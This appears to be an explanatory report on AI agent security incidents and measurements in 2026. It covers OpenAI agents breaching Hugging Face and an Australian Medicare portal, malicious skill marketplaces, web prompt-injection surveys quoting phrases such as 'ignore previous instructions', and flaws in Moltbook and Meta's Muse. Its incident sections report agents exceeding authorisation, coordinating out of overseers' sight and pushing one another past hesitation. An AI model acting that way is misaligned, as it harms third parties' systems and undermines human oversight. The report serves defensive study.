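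- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, the security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the service. This erased the message board, but the people in charge did not know how important it was. By 8 July, the agents had built another.
- On 19 July, an alert finally led to a full investigation. Hugging Face had already detected the intruder and disclosed the attack three days earlier.

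OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In tests after the incident, using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore good evidence of what the models can do without the safeguards, but not of how often a public product would do the same.

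Something like prompt injection happened among these agents, although nobody outside OpenAI attacked them. One agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

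The first public account of the incident was incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a breakout from a "highly isolated environment" during one evaluation. A week later, it added that the models had also used exposed credentials for accounts on four other services. Only the August report described the message board that had existed since May. OpenAI called the early findings preliminary, and anyone citing a new incident should expect similar changes.

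### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare breach did less damage, but the agent's task was much more ordinary. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent found that it could use the public reporting form to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

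OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. It told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that the models had been trying to look up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". As in the Hugging Face incident, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. But nobody had asked it to attack anything, so the incident shows that a persistent agent can break into a system while trying to answer a research question.

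Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the situation "obviously unacceptable". He also said that the investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

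Osmonbekov (2026) reported in August, in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that Meta, like OpenAI, had admitted that its agents had gone rogue.

### Why the cause matters

Many security products filter what an agent reads for hostile instructions. This helps only when an incident begins with hostile text.

| Cause | Case | What an input filter could do | What else might have helped |
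|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | EchoLeak (exploit) | Catch the email, though Microsoft's filter missed it | Blocking all images from outside the company |
| Compromised supplier | Nx | Very little, because the script ran outside the agent | Preventing other programs from switching off approvals |
| User granted too much | Muse and the home address | Nothing | Asking again before each new recipient |
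| Agent exceeded its instructions | Medicare portal | Nothing, because the task was legitimate | Limiting which requests the agent could send to outside sites |

The Hugging Face incident is a partial exception, because a filter on the message board might have caught the "GO" message. But the filter would not have stopped the first agent from leaving a note, or removed the agents' reason to look for answers elsewhere.

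*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that limits on an agent's actions guard against more causes of forbidden requests than filters do, because they block such requests whatever the cause. A monitor that allowed the research agent only to search and read public pages would have blocked the requests that broke into the Medicare portal, without having to determine why the agent made them.

Such limits do little for users like Robb, because the permission itself was wrong, and a monitor would have found that it allowed every message Muse sent. Reducing these mistakes depends on the design of the approval screen, narrow defaults, and permissions that expire when the task ends.

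### What cases can prove

An exploit proves that an attack worked on one version of a product under the researcher's test conditions. It refutes a claim that the attack is impossible and shows where a defence failed. An incident proves that a failure occurred outside a staged test. Neither can show how often agents fail, because that would require a count of all failures and all the occasions on which an agent could have failed.

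The public count of failures is incomplete, partly because reporting is largely voluntary. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models. The list did not include the Medicare breach, one of the most serious cases, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month and had notified Services Australia six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the breach was left out because OpenAI's reporting rules put cases that affect third parties on a slower track.

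OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records. A company that doesn't search will have fewer incidents to report, so a company that reports few incidents may have safe agents or may not have looked. An outside expert quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* said some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face.

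Victims may also be unaware of a theft. An EchoLeak theft would have looked like a broken image, and a ShadowLeak theft might have left no trace on the victim's own systems. Microsoft operates Copilot and can examine its records, so its statement that it knew of no exploitation is some evidence that none occurred. However, a theft could have happened without appearing in those records.

Striking cases are also more likely to be published. Researchers present the attack that emptied an inbox, but rarely report the many attempts that an agent ignored. Zenity is unusual in describing some of its failures, including a first version of its website that Atlas immediately refused to follow. Robb's story spread because an agent seemed to have acted against its owner, and sales in which Muse worked properly would not have been news.

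## Measurements of add-ons, exposed systems and attacks in the wild

Single exploits and incidents don't show how common a problem is, so some researchers try to measure that directly. They download and scan the listings of skill marketplaces, look for agent software that accepts connections from anyone on the internet, or search billions of web pages for text addressed to AI agents. There is far too much material for people to read, so a program scans it and people check some of what it flags. Published shares of dangerous skills range from 0.16 to 26 percent, mostly because the studies count different things.

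### Risky skills and malicious skills

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from the marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Some of the missing skills may have been malicious and already taken down.

A pattern scanner searched the instructions and scripts for warning signs, such as code that reads passwords or runs a downloaded program. A second set of tools looked for injected instructions, hidden text and stored secrets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged every skill that either stage had picked out. The final result was that 26.1 percent of the skills had at least one vulnerability. (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a 2026 analysis, attaches this percentage to all 42,447 skills, although it applies only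 to the 31,132.)

"Vulnerability" here covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that someone could use to do harm. A skill can count as vulnerable for installing a software library without specifying the version. Only 5.2 percent of the skills had patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malice, and legitimate security testing tools can contain those patterns too.

To check the method, two security researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing its results and judged 63 to be vulnerable. The method had found 52 of these and had wrongly flagged 8 others. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 86.7 percent, and its recall, the share of vulnerable skills it finds, was 82.5 percent.

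A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked only for deliberate malice in 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces. Scanning flagged 4,287. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what the skill did. Two of the researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 skills that sent the fake keys out, contacted an undocumented site, unpacked hidden code or tried to gain administrator rights. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the 98,380.

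That number could be too low or too high. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9 percent were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the candidates. Another 93.2 percent contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test, so what those skills would have done later is unknown. However, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) used the same 157 skills to test scanners, and further human review found that some were benign. The marketplaces had removed all 157 after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation, but a marketplace has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers call malicious.

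### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. If 1 percent of 500,000 components are malicious, a scanner that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 4,500 malicious components and 24,750 harmless ones.

- Of the 5,000 malicious components, it flags 4,500.
- Of the 495,000 harmless ones, it flags 24,750.
- Of its 29,250 flags, 4,500 are right, or about 15 percent.

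In general, if *p* is the share of components that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, there are so many harmless components that wrongly flagging even a low percentage of them can produce more false alarms than true ones. In this example, most of the scanner's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of harmless components.

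The scanner in *Agent Skills in the Wild* is close to this imaginary one. It wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless skills, or 5.8 percent. Its flags were still right 87 percent of the time, because almost a third of the skills in the test were vulnerable. If only 1 percent had been vulnerable, about one flag in eight would have been right. Precision measured on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a marketplace where what the scanner looks for is much rarer.

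Liu, Chen and colleagues had the same problem, confirming only 3.7 percent of the skills their first scan flagged. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a more selective scanner, which flagged only 620 of 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. Human reviewers confirmed 400 of those, or about 65 percent. The 220 false alarms were about 0.15 percent of all the skills scanned. But the reviewers looked only at flagged skills, so nobody knows how many malicious ones the scanner missed.

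Reviewers in *Agent Skills in the Wild* needed 15 to 30 minutes to check each skill by hand. At 15 minutes each, one person would need more than 7,300 hours to check the 29,250 flags in the example. A *Technical Report* (2026) on threats from agent skills reports 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and says there wasn't time to review every flag.

### The companies' counts

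In February 2026, security companies found far higher shares of malicious skills on ClawHub. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that the service used a language model to analyse more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in "hundreds" of them. It adds that many of the flagged skills were merely insecure. But all 314 skills from one user, hightower6eu, were malicious, and these alone made up about a tenth of the skills analysed.

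These uploads belonged to a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. Its skills typically posed as useful tools and tricked people into installing a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. According to *ASTELD* (2026), Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, Bitdefender then counted at least 824 among more than 10,700, and later reports put the total at 1,184.

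By the end of May, the share was much lower. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published the marketplace's own automated verdicts on 67,453 skills. The verdict was "malicious" for 206 of them and "suspicious" for 25,504. (Koc and colleagues also describe the count of 824 as Koi's, not Bitdefender's.)

| Count | Marketplace | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
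| Koi Security, in *ASTELD* | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, in *ASTELD* | ClawHub | 10,700+ | 824+ | about 8% |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| *MalSkills* | Seven marketplaces | 150,108 | 400 | 0.3% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Timing probably explains much of the difference. Koi and Bitdefender looked at ClawHub when it was small and in the middle of a bulk upload. ClawHub later removed or blocked many malicious skills while the number of ordinary ones grew quickly. The other marketplaces mostly index public code repositories, so skills that an attacker uploads in bulk to ClawHub don't necessarily appear in them.

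A few attackers also account for most of the malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills that two researchers had verified by hand, all from only 50 ClawHub accounts. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, one actor was behind 54 percent of the confirmed cases. If such an actor uploads another 300 copies of a malicious skill, the share of malicious skills rises sharply, although the number of attackers stays the same.

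Sampling also affects measured rates. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 listings and deliberately favoured moderately popular skills. It found an average of 4.1 listings per publisher on skillsmp and 1.7 on ClawHub, so a few prolific publishers can skew a rate more easily on skillsmp than on ClawHub.

None of these shares measures a user's chance of installing something malicious, which also depends on how often each skill is downloaded. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's 65,175 listings accounted for 47 percent of all downloads up to 22 June 2026. A malicious skill near the top of the download rankings could reach thousands of people. Users can't rely on other users to warn them, since 78 percent of the listings had neither a star nor a comment.

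### Why malware scanners miss hostile instructions

Antivirus programs mainly compare files with known malicious code and check the reputation of web addresses. A skill can be dangerous without containing anything these checks would detect. The "Yahoo Finance" skill by hightower6eu contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its instructions told Windows users to download a password-protected archive from another site and run the program inside. Antivirus engines did recognise that program as malicious, but it wasn't part of the skill.

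A skill may not need a program to do harm. *Agent Skills in the Wild* gives the example of an instruction to summarise the user's SSH keys (files that give access to other computers) and include them in the answer. Because the instruction is an ordinary English sentence, a scanner has to work out what an agent would do with it and whether the skill's stated purpose justifies that.

Scanners that use a language model can attempt this, but they flag many legitimate skills, which can need the same access as malicious ones. For example, a skill that publishes a website needs to run commands and use a password, as does a skill that steals the password. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on ClawHub: a search for suspicious code patterns, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. Of the flagged skills, 82 percent were flagged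 by only one scanner.

The scanners disagree because they inspect different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub ultimately classified as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. SkillSpector did flag 75 percent of the skills classified as "suspicious". These figures don't measure the scanners' accuracy, because a language model produced the final verdicts after receiving the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues state that the verdicts are not ground truth. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the marketplace, and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

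Xiong and Zhang compared scanners with human judgement. Two people with security experience reviewed 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those that deserved a closer look. The table gives rates weighted to the 276 skills from which the researchers drew their sample.

| Scanner | Share of the people's flags it also raised | Share of its own flags that people agreed with |
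|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Code patterns | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Their criteria included undisclosed risks to privacy or money as well as malice, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the "clean" skills on ClawHub are attacks. The 276 skills also had to be identical to copies archived in March, which excludes skills added or updated since then.

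In the base-rate example, requiring a second scanner with the same error rates to agree would raise precision from 15 to 77 percent if the two scanners' mistakes were independent. Together they would still catch 81 percent of the malicious components. Real scanners agree far less often because they look for different problems. In Koc and colleagues' data, all three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.7 percent of cases, so requiring agreement would let most of the flagged skills through.

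Attackers can also test a skill against the scanners before publishing it. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. By AIR's own count, the skill reached 26,000 agents. ClawHub's maintainers warned that VirusTotal's scanning is "not a silver bullet" against well-hidden prompt injection, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

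### What Ox Security found in 542,207 components

In the largest of these studies, Ox Security, which sells software security tools, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, the main sources of JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 26 percent of the skills Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description). None of the flagged skills ran code on installation. Among the flagged MCP servers, 22 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16 percent ran code when installed or loaded.

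These are shares of flagged components, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills contain prompt injection. The magazine's account also omits the number of flags and how many of them people checked, so the base-rate problem could affect the results.

The figure is zero because a skill is usually a folder of text and scripts that does nothing until an agent reads it. An npm package, by contrast, can run a script automatically during installation, which makes installation a good time to look for malware. Harmful code in a skill can still run once an agent reads it, so the zero does not show that skills are free of malware, and a scanner that only watches installations is of little use for them. Ox also found that 44 percent of the flagged skills contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

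*MalSkillBench* seems to contradict Ox, because most of its 703 malicious skills attacked through code and few used prompt injection. Liu, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that both could be right, depending on how attacks are classified. They found 84 percent of the vulnerabilities in the malicious skills they studied in the instruction file and only 8.5 percent in scripts, yet the most common technique was downloading and running outside code. Researchers could classify an instruction to run a download command as text because of the file it is in, or as code because of what it does.

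### MCP servers

MCP servers are harder to inspect than skills because their code often runs on somebody else's computer. Ox found that 67 percent ran on machines controlled by their publishers, where outsiders can't verify which code is running. Ox could identify the owner of the source code for 70 percent of the servers, compared with 93 percent of npm packages. Looking for suspicious updates would miss most of the malicious servers, since 82 percent were already malicious in the first version Ox observed.

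Some studies measure what a server can do rather than what its publisher intended. The security company Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky capability. One in four MCP servers exposed agents to code execution (Help Net Security, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, 2026). Half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted content and had access to sensitive data, so each of these servers alone supplied all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A stranger could exploit such a server by emailing the running example's assistant, even if the server's developer was honest.

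Noma also points out that users often configure MCP servers to fetch the newest version each time the agent loads them. Skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. A scan of a skill therefore stays valid until the next update, while a scan of an MCP server may be out of date the next day.

### Exposed systems

Services such as Shodan and Censys contact addresses across the internet and record the responses. Researchers count exposed OpenClaw installations by searching these records for features of OpenClaw's web management page. They can then contact each address to check whether the installation is still running and whether it requires a password.

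The number of exposed OpenClaw installations depends on what researchers count. The total is largest if it includes every address that has ever shown an OpenClaw page, smaller if it includes only installations running today, and smallest if it includes only those that let a stranger in without a password. One installation can appear at several addresses, and a search for the name OpenClaw can miss copies that still use the older names Clawdbot or Moltbot. Some of the machines may also be decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

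These differences can be large, as they are for MCP servers. In four scans in July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active servers on the internet. Two months earlier, Censys had estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints, about 33 times as many. The count of 640 is a lower bound because it includes only servers that the researchers found through eleven public sources and confirmed as active. Censys's estimate covers everything related to MCP.

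The servers also come and go quickly. The third scan confirmed 464 servers. The fourth, three days later, confirmed 296, and 193 of the earlier 464 had disappeared. A count of every server seen over a month can therefore be much higher than the number running on any one day.

Exposure scans only detect whether an installation can be reached from outside. They miss an OpenClaw installation on a home computer that outsiders can't reach, even though the assistant still reads email from strangers. Conversely, a reachable installation with a strong password and up-to-date software may be fairly safe.

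### Planted instructions on the public web

Researchers use Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, to search for prompt injection on websites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from its October 2025 edition for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Together with results from Censys and Shodan, this produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. They reviewed similar matches in groups and unclear ones individually, and confirmed 15,387 injections.

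In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 pages contained an injection, about 8 per million. They came from only 285 hosts, because a site that puts an injection in its page template repeats it on every page. Most injections were invisible to human visitors.

The next table shows what the injections were meant to do. Some had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
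| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these texts come from site owners who want to keep AI crawlers away, confuse them or get a better summary. Only 13 were written to steal data, and 9 of those were only requests for the system prompt. Another 157, in the disruption group, contained commands, for example to delete a database.

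Google published a similar survey in April 2026. The company searched Common Crawl for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. It did not see attackers using the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from a very small base.

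The attacks look crude partly because the search was for well-known phrases and would miss attacks that don't use them. The best attack in the late-2025 competition, for example, presented the conversation as a simulation, which can be done without any of those phrases. The search would also miss a hostile site that shows its instructions only to AI agents and gives Common Crawl's crawler a harmless page.

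Security companies look for individual attacks on live sites and find more dangerous ones. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten that Forcepoint found. One gave full instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, one asked for a secret API key, and one told coding agents to delete files. Others were milder, including one that told the AI to credit a particular person and recommend his consulting services.

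Zscaler, another security company, documented two campaigns in which attackers pushed their pages up in search results so that agents would find them. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of hidden text intended to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

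### Did any agent obey?

A planted instruction does no harm until an agent follows it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* doesn't identify any agent that made the PayPal payment or followed any of Forcepoint's other examples. Google and Khodayari et al. searched web pages, which don't record what visiting agents did. Evidence of the agents' actions is in the logs of their users and makers.

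To test whether models would follow injected instructions, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 pages with different injections, prepared each in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise them. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models were the most vulnerable, following it in 8 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text. Closed commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 runs. In six cases, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

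These rates are lower than many from benchmarks and competitions, where skilled people write the attacks. They also come from models that could only write a summary, and so could not send an email or make a payment even when an injection succeeded. Some of the apparent resistance arose because certain models could not process long pages.

The surveys also leave out email, the route of attack that matters most to the email assistant. Common Crawl doesn't contain private inboxes, or most social media and other pages behind a login. Mail providers are much better placed to count the hostile emails that strangers send to assistants, and the makers of those assistants could check how many worked.

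## What makers claimed for new platforms and what researchers found

Someone deciding whether to trust a new agent platform has little to go on except what its maker and early users say. Those statements can be compared with what researchers found soon after two launches in 2026, Moltbook in January and Meta's Muse in September. A flaw may contradict a specific claim or concern something the maker never promised. It can also show that one layer of defence limited the damage after another failed.

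Slogans are hard to test because no single flaw proves that a product isn't "safe". Researchers can more easily test a specific claim, such as that all outgoing data passes through one checkpoint. The most useful claims are therefore usually in technical documents, which also tend to be more cautious than the advertising.

### The praise for Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, called itself the "front page of the agent internet" and reported 1.5 million registered agents. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". He noted that the agents were organising themselves and discussing how to speak privately.

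The founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", and said AI had turned a vision of the site's architecture into working software. These statements were about the site's scale, its novelty and the agents' autonomy, not security.

### The exposed database

On 31 January, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors. Within minutes they found a key to its database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that publishing this kind of key is normal. Moltbook used Supabase, a hosted database service, and the key does little more than identify the project if the developer has set rules about who may read or change each record. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database.

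The database contained:

- login keys for 1.5 million agents, each of which was enough to take over that agent's account;
- about 35,000 email addresses, most of them apparently from a sign-up list for a planned developer product;
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included keys for other services, such as OpenAI's.

The researchers also changed a live post to confirm that they could. Posts on Moltbook were already untrusted text, but an attacker with access to the database could have put hostile instructions into the most popular agents' posts, which other agents were most likely to read. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, writes that potentially millions of agents could have acted on such instructions, while Wiz writes of thousands. The higher estimate relies on the site's own count of agents, which the same article questions.

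Moltbook's team responded quickly, closing the last gap just under three hours after Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC. The team needed four rounds of fixes because the researchers kept finding more exposed data. For 75 minutes after the first fix, anyone could still edit posts. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had also found the flaw. Wiz reports no sign of misuse, but if two parties found the flaw independently, an attacker could have found it too.

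The exposure broke an implied promise of privacy, though it didn't contradict any explicit security claim. Agents had exchanged passwords and keys in messages that their owners would have assumed were private. The cause was an ordinary database setup mistake, which a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented.

### How many people were behind the agents

The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. An agent normally has an owner, since a person has to install it and connect it to accounts, but the number of owners shows that far fewer than 1.5 million separate participants had joined. The site didn't limit registrations, so one person with a short script could have created a million agents. People could also post as "agents" themselves, because the site didn't check whether a language model had written a post.

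Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but the number of owners supports only part of this. An average of 88 agents per owner could mean that most owners ran a large fleet, or that most ran one agent while a few people registered hundreds of thousands. The number of owners also doesn't show how many posts came from agents acting on their own and how many from people directing them. Karpathy may have been partly right that the agents were organising themselves, but the site had no way to verify it.

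### What the admirers said next

By 2 February, Karpathy was calling the agents' conversations "a dumpster fire" and advising people not to run such software on their own computers. He had tried it only in an isolated environment, and said that "even then I was scared". According to Roytburg, Karpathy changed his tone after experimenting with agent systems himself, so the Wiz report may not have been the reason.

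The headline of Roytburg's article, that "top AI leaders" are begging people to stay away, overstates its contents. Karpathy is the only admirer it quotes warning people. The other prominent voice is Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, who had called OpenClaw "basically a weaponized aerosol" before Wiz published anything. His main concern was that users were giving the software access to all their passwords.

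OpenClaw's own documentation is more cautious than the early praise. It warns of prompt injection, which could let a hostile Moltbook post take over an OpenClaw agent. Such a takeover would surprise someone who had read only the excited posts on X.

### How Meta designed Muse

Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. The company stressed safety and privacy in its announcement, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. The same day, it published a long technical description of the product's defences, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, in which Sheasha (2026) writes that "any agent like this will still make mistakes" and that attackers will sometimes reach the agent through the data it reads. The engineers therefore assumed that the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage, an approach that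 Christodorescu and colleagues also recommend.

The design has several layers:

- Each user has a separate virtual machine in the cloud, which keeps one person's agent away from everyone else's data.
- Inside that machine, the agent, its tools and its working files run in a further enclosure, the "runtime cell". Administrator rights inside the cell don't carry over to the rest of the machine.
- Real passwords and access tokens stay outside the cell. The agent works with stand-ins, and a separate program inserts the real ones as a request leaves, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*.
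- Separate models and classifiers inspect the text going into and out of the main model for signs of prompt injection and other threats.
- A program called Sentinel controls everything that leaves the machine. As SiliconANGLE describes it, Sentinel looks for a policy that permits the action and asks the user if it finds none.

Sentinel is a reference monitor. Sheasha claims that every interaction with the outside world goes through it and that the agent can't override it. Both claims are testable. Christodorescu and colleagues call these properties complete mediation and tamper resistance.

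Suppose the email assistant from the running example is a Muse agent, and a stranger emails it an instruction to forward the owner's tax documents. The classifiers might detect the instruction. If they miss it and the model follows it, Sentinel should find no policy that covers the stranger's address and ask the owner for approval. This protection is weaker if the owner has already chosen "allow always", as in the case of the seller whose Muse gave out his home address.

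Meta also opened its bug bounty programme for Muse to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000. It offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, so Meta evidently expected some injections to succeed.

#### Promises and warnings

Meta announced a privacy feature called "Confidential VM" that wasn't ready at launch. It would encrypt a user's whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. Until it arrives, company policy rather than encryption keeps Meta's employees out of users' data. Meta said it would publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but gave no dates for either.

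Employees who tested Muse up to the week of the launch had mixed results, according to AI Central's summary of a Reuters report. One was happy with how it managed travel for a three-week honeymoon. In another case, the agent worked around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, replied that errors were inevitable but that the team had built the whole architecture around safety, security and privacy. His statement that errors were inevitable matches Sheasha's post.

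Meta's documents on its newer model, Muse Wonder, show the same difference in tone. The company called it "our most aligned model to date", but in the model card, the technical document published with the model, it acknowledges errors in multi-step reasoning. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta also recommends having a person confirm any irreversible action, which would include paying bills.

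### The rush before the launch

A month after the launch, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers had found serious flaws in the outermost layer. Muse's virtual machines run on KVM, a part of Linux that lets one physical computer host many simulated ones. In a KVM escape, code inside a virtual machine breaks out and reaches the host computer, and possibly other users' machines. At least one flaw was related to a KVM bug that became public in July.

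In an internal post on 18 September, three Meta managers wrote that "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" was one reason for an urgent security effort. The effort began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched twelve days after the start, so some of the work probably continued while the public was using it. The teams reduced the number of systems that agents could reach and restricted which network addresses the agents' host machines could contact.

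Some of Koebler's claims are better supported than others. The managers' post confirms the security push and the reason for it. Internal documents and an anonymous Meta employee both support the claim that an ordinary user could have reached sensitive Meta databases. But only the employee calls the fixes "half-baked protections" and says that many senior engineers consider a massive data breach inevitable. Koebler also notes that such a push isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch.

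Meta's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private", but didn't mention the escapes. Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio* gives more of the statement, in which the spokesperson said Meta had improved Muse through internal testing and its bounty programme and was continuing to do so.

Engineers found the flaws before the launch, so the flaws don't contradict the published design if they were fixed by then. They show how much security depends on the virtual machine. According to Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*, the security researcher Patrick Wardle said that a breach of the virtual machine's boundary could have much wider consequences than an ordinary application flaw.

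### Two flaws in September

Wardle had found a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let other programs on the same computer control a user's Muse. On 22 September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* that Meta knew about the flaw but had not commented or released a fix. By the end of that week, Meta had fixed it and called the risk low, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. The same article reports that malware could have sent Muse's audio recordings to an outside server and gained access to the user's account.

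The attack required malware already running on the Mac. Such malware can do plenty of harm without Muse, so Meta's rating is defensible. However, controlling the agent could also give the malware access to accounts the user had connected only in the cloud. Sheasha's post describes the defences of the cloud machine and mentions the apps only briefly, so this flaw falls outside what Meta had claimed.

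A researcher in the bounty programme reported the other flaw, which could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. The attacker first had to get the user to ask Muse to process a link to a hostile page, for example by summarising the page. The user then had to click "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice.

Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2. Asianet Newsable calls this the company's second-highest severity level, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, calls it the third-highest of five, which would fit a scale that starts at zero. Meta later lowered the rating to SEV-3 and told reporters the original rating was a mistake. It also made its Muse safety warning more prominent.

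The prompt could have stopped the attack, but one careless click by the owner would have exposed the whole mailbox. Meta had warned in its Rule of Two that users may confirm such warnings blindly. A clearer warning helps, but the last defence is still the user's judgement.

### What Meta paid researchers for

On 2 November, Meta published results from the bounty programme. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions, and describes five of the findings.

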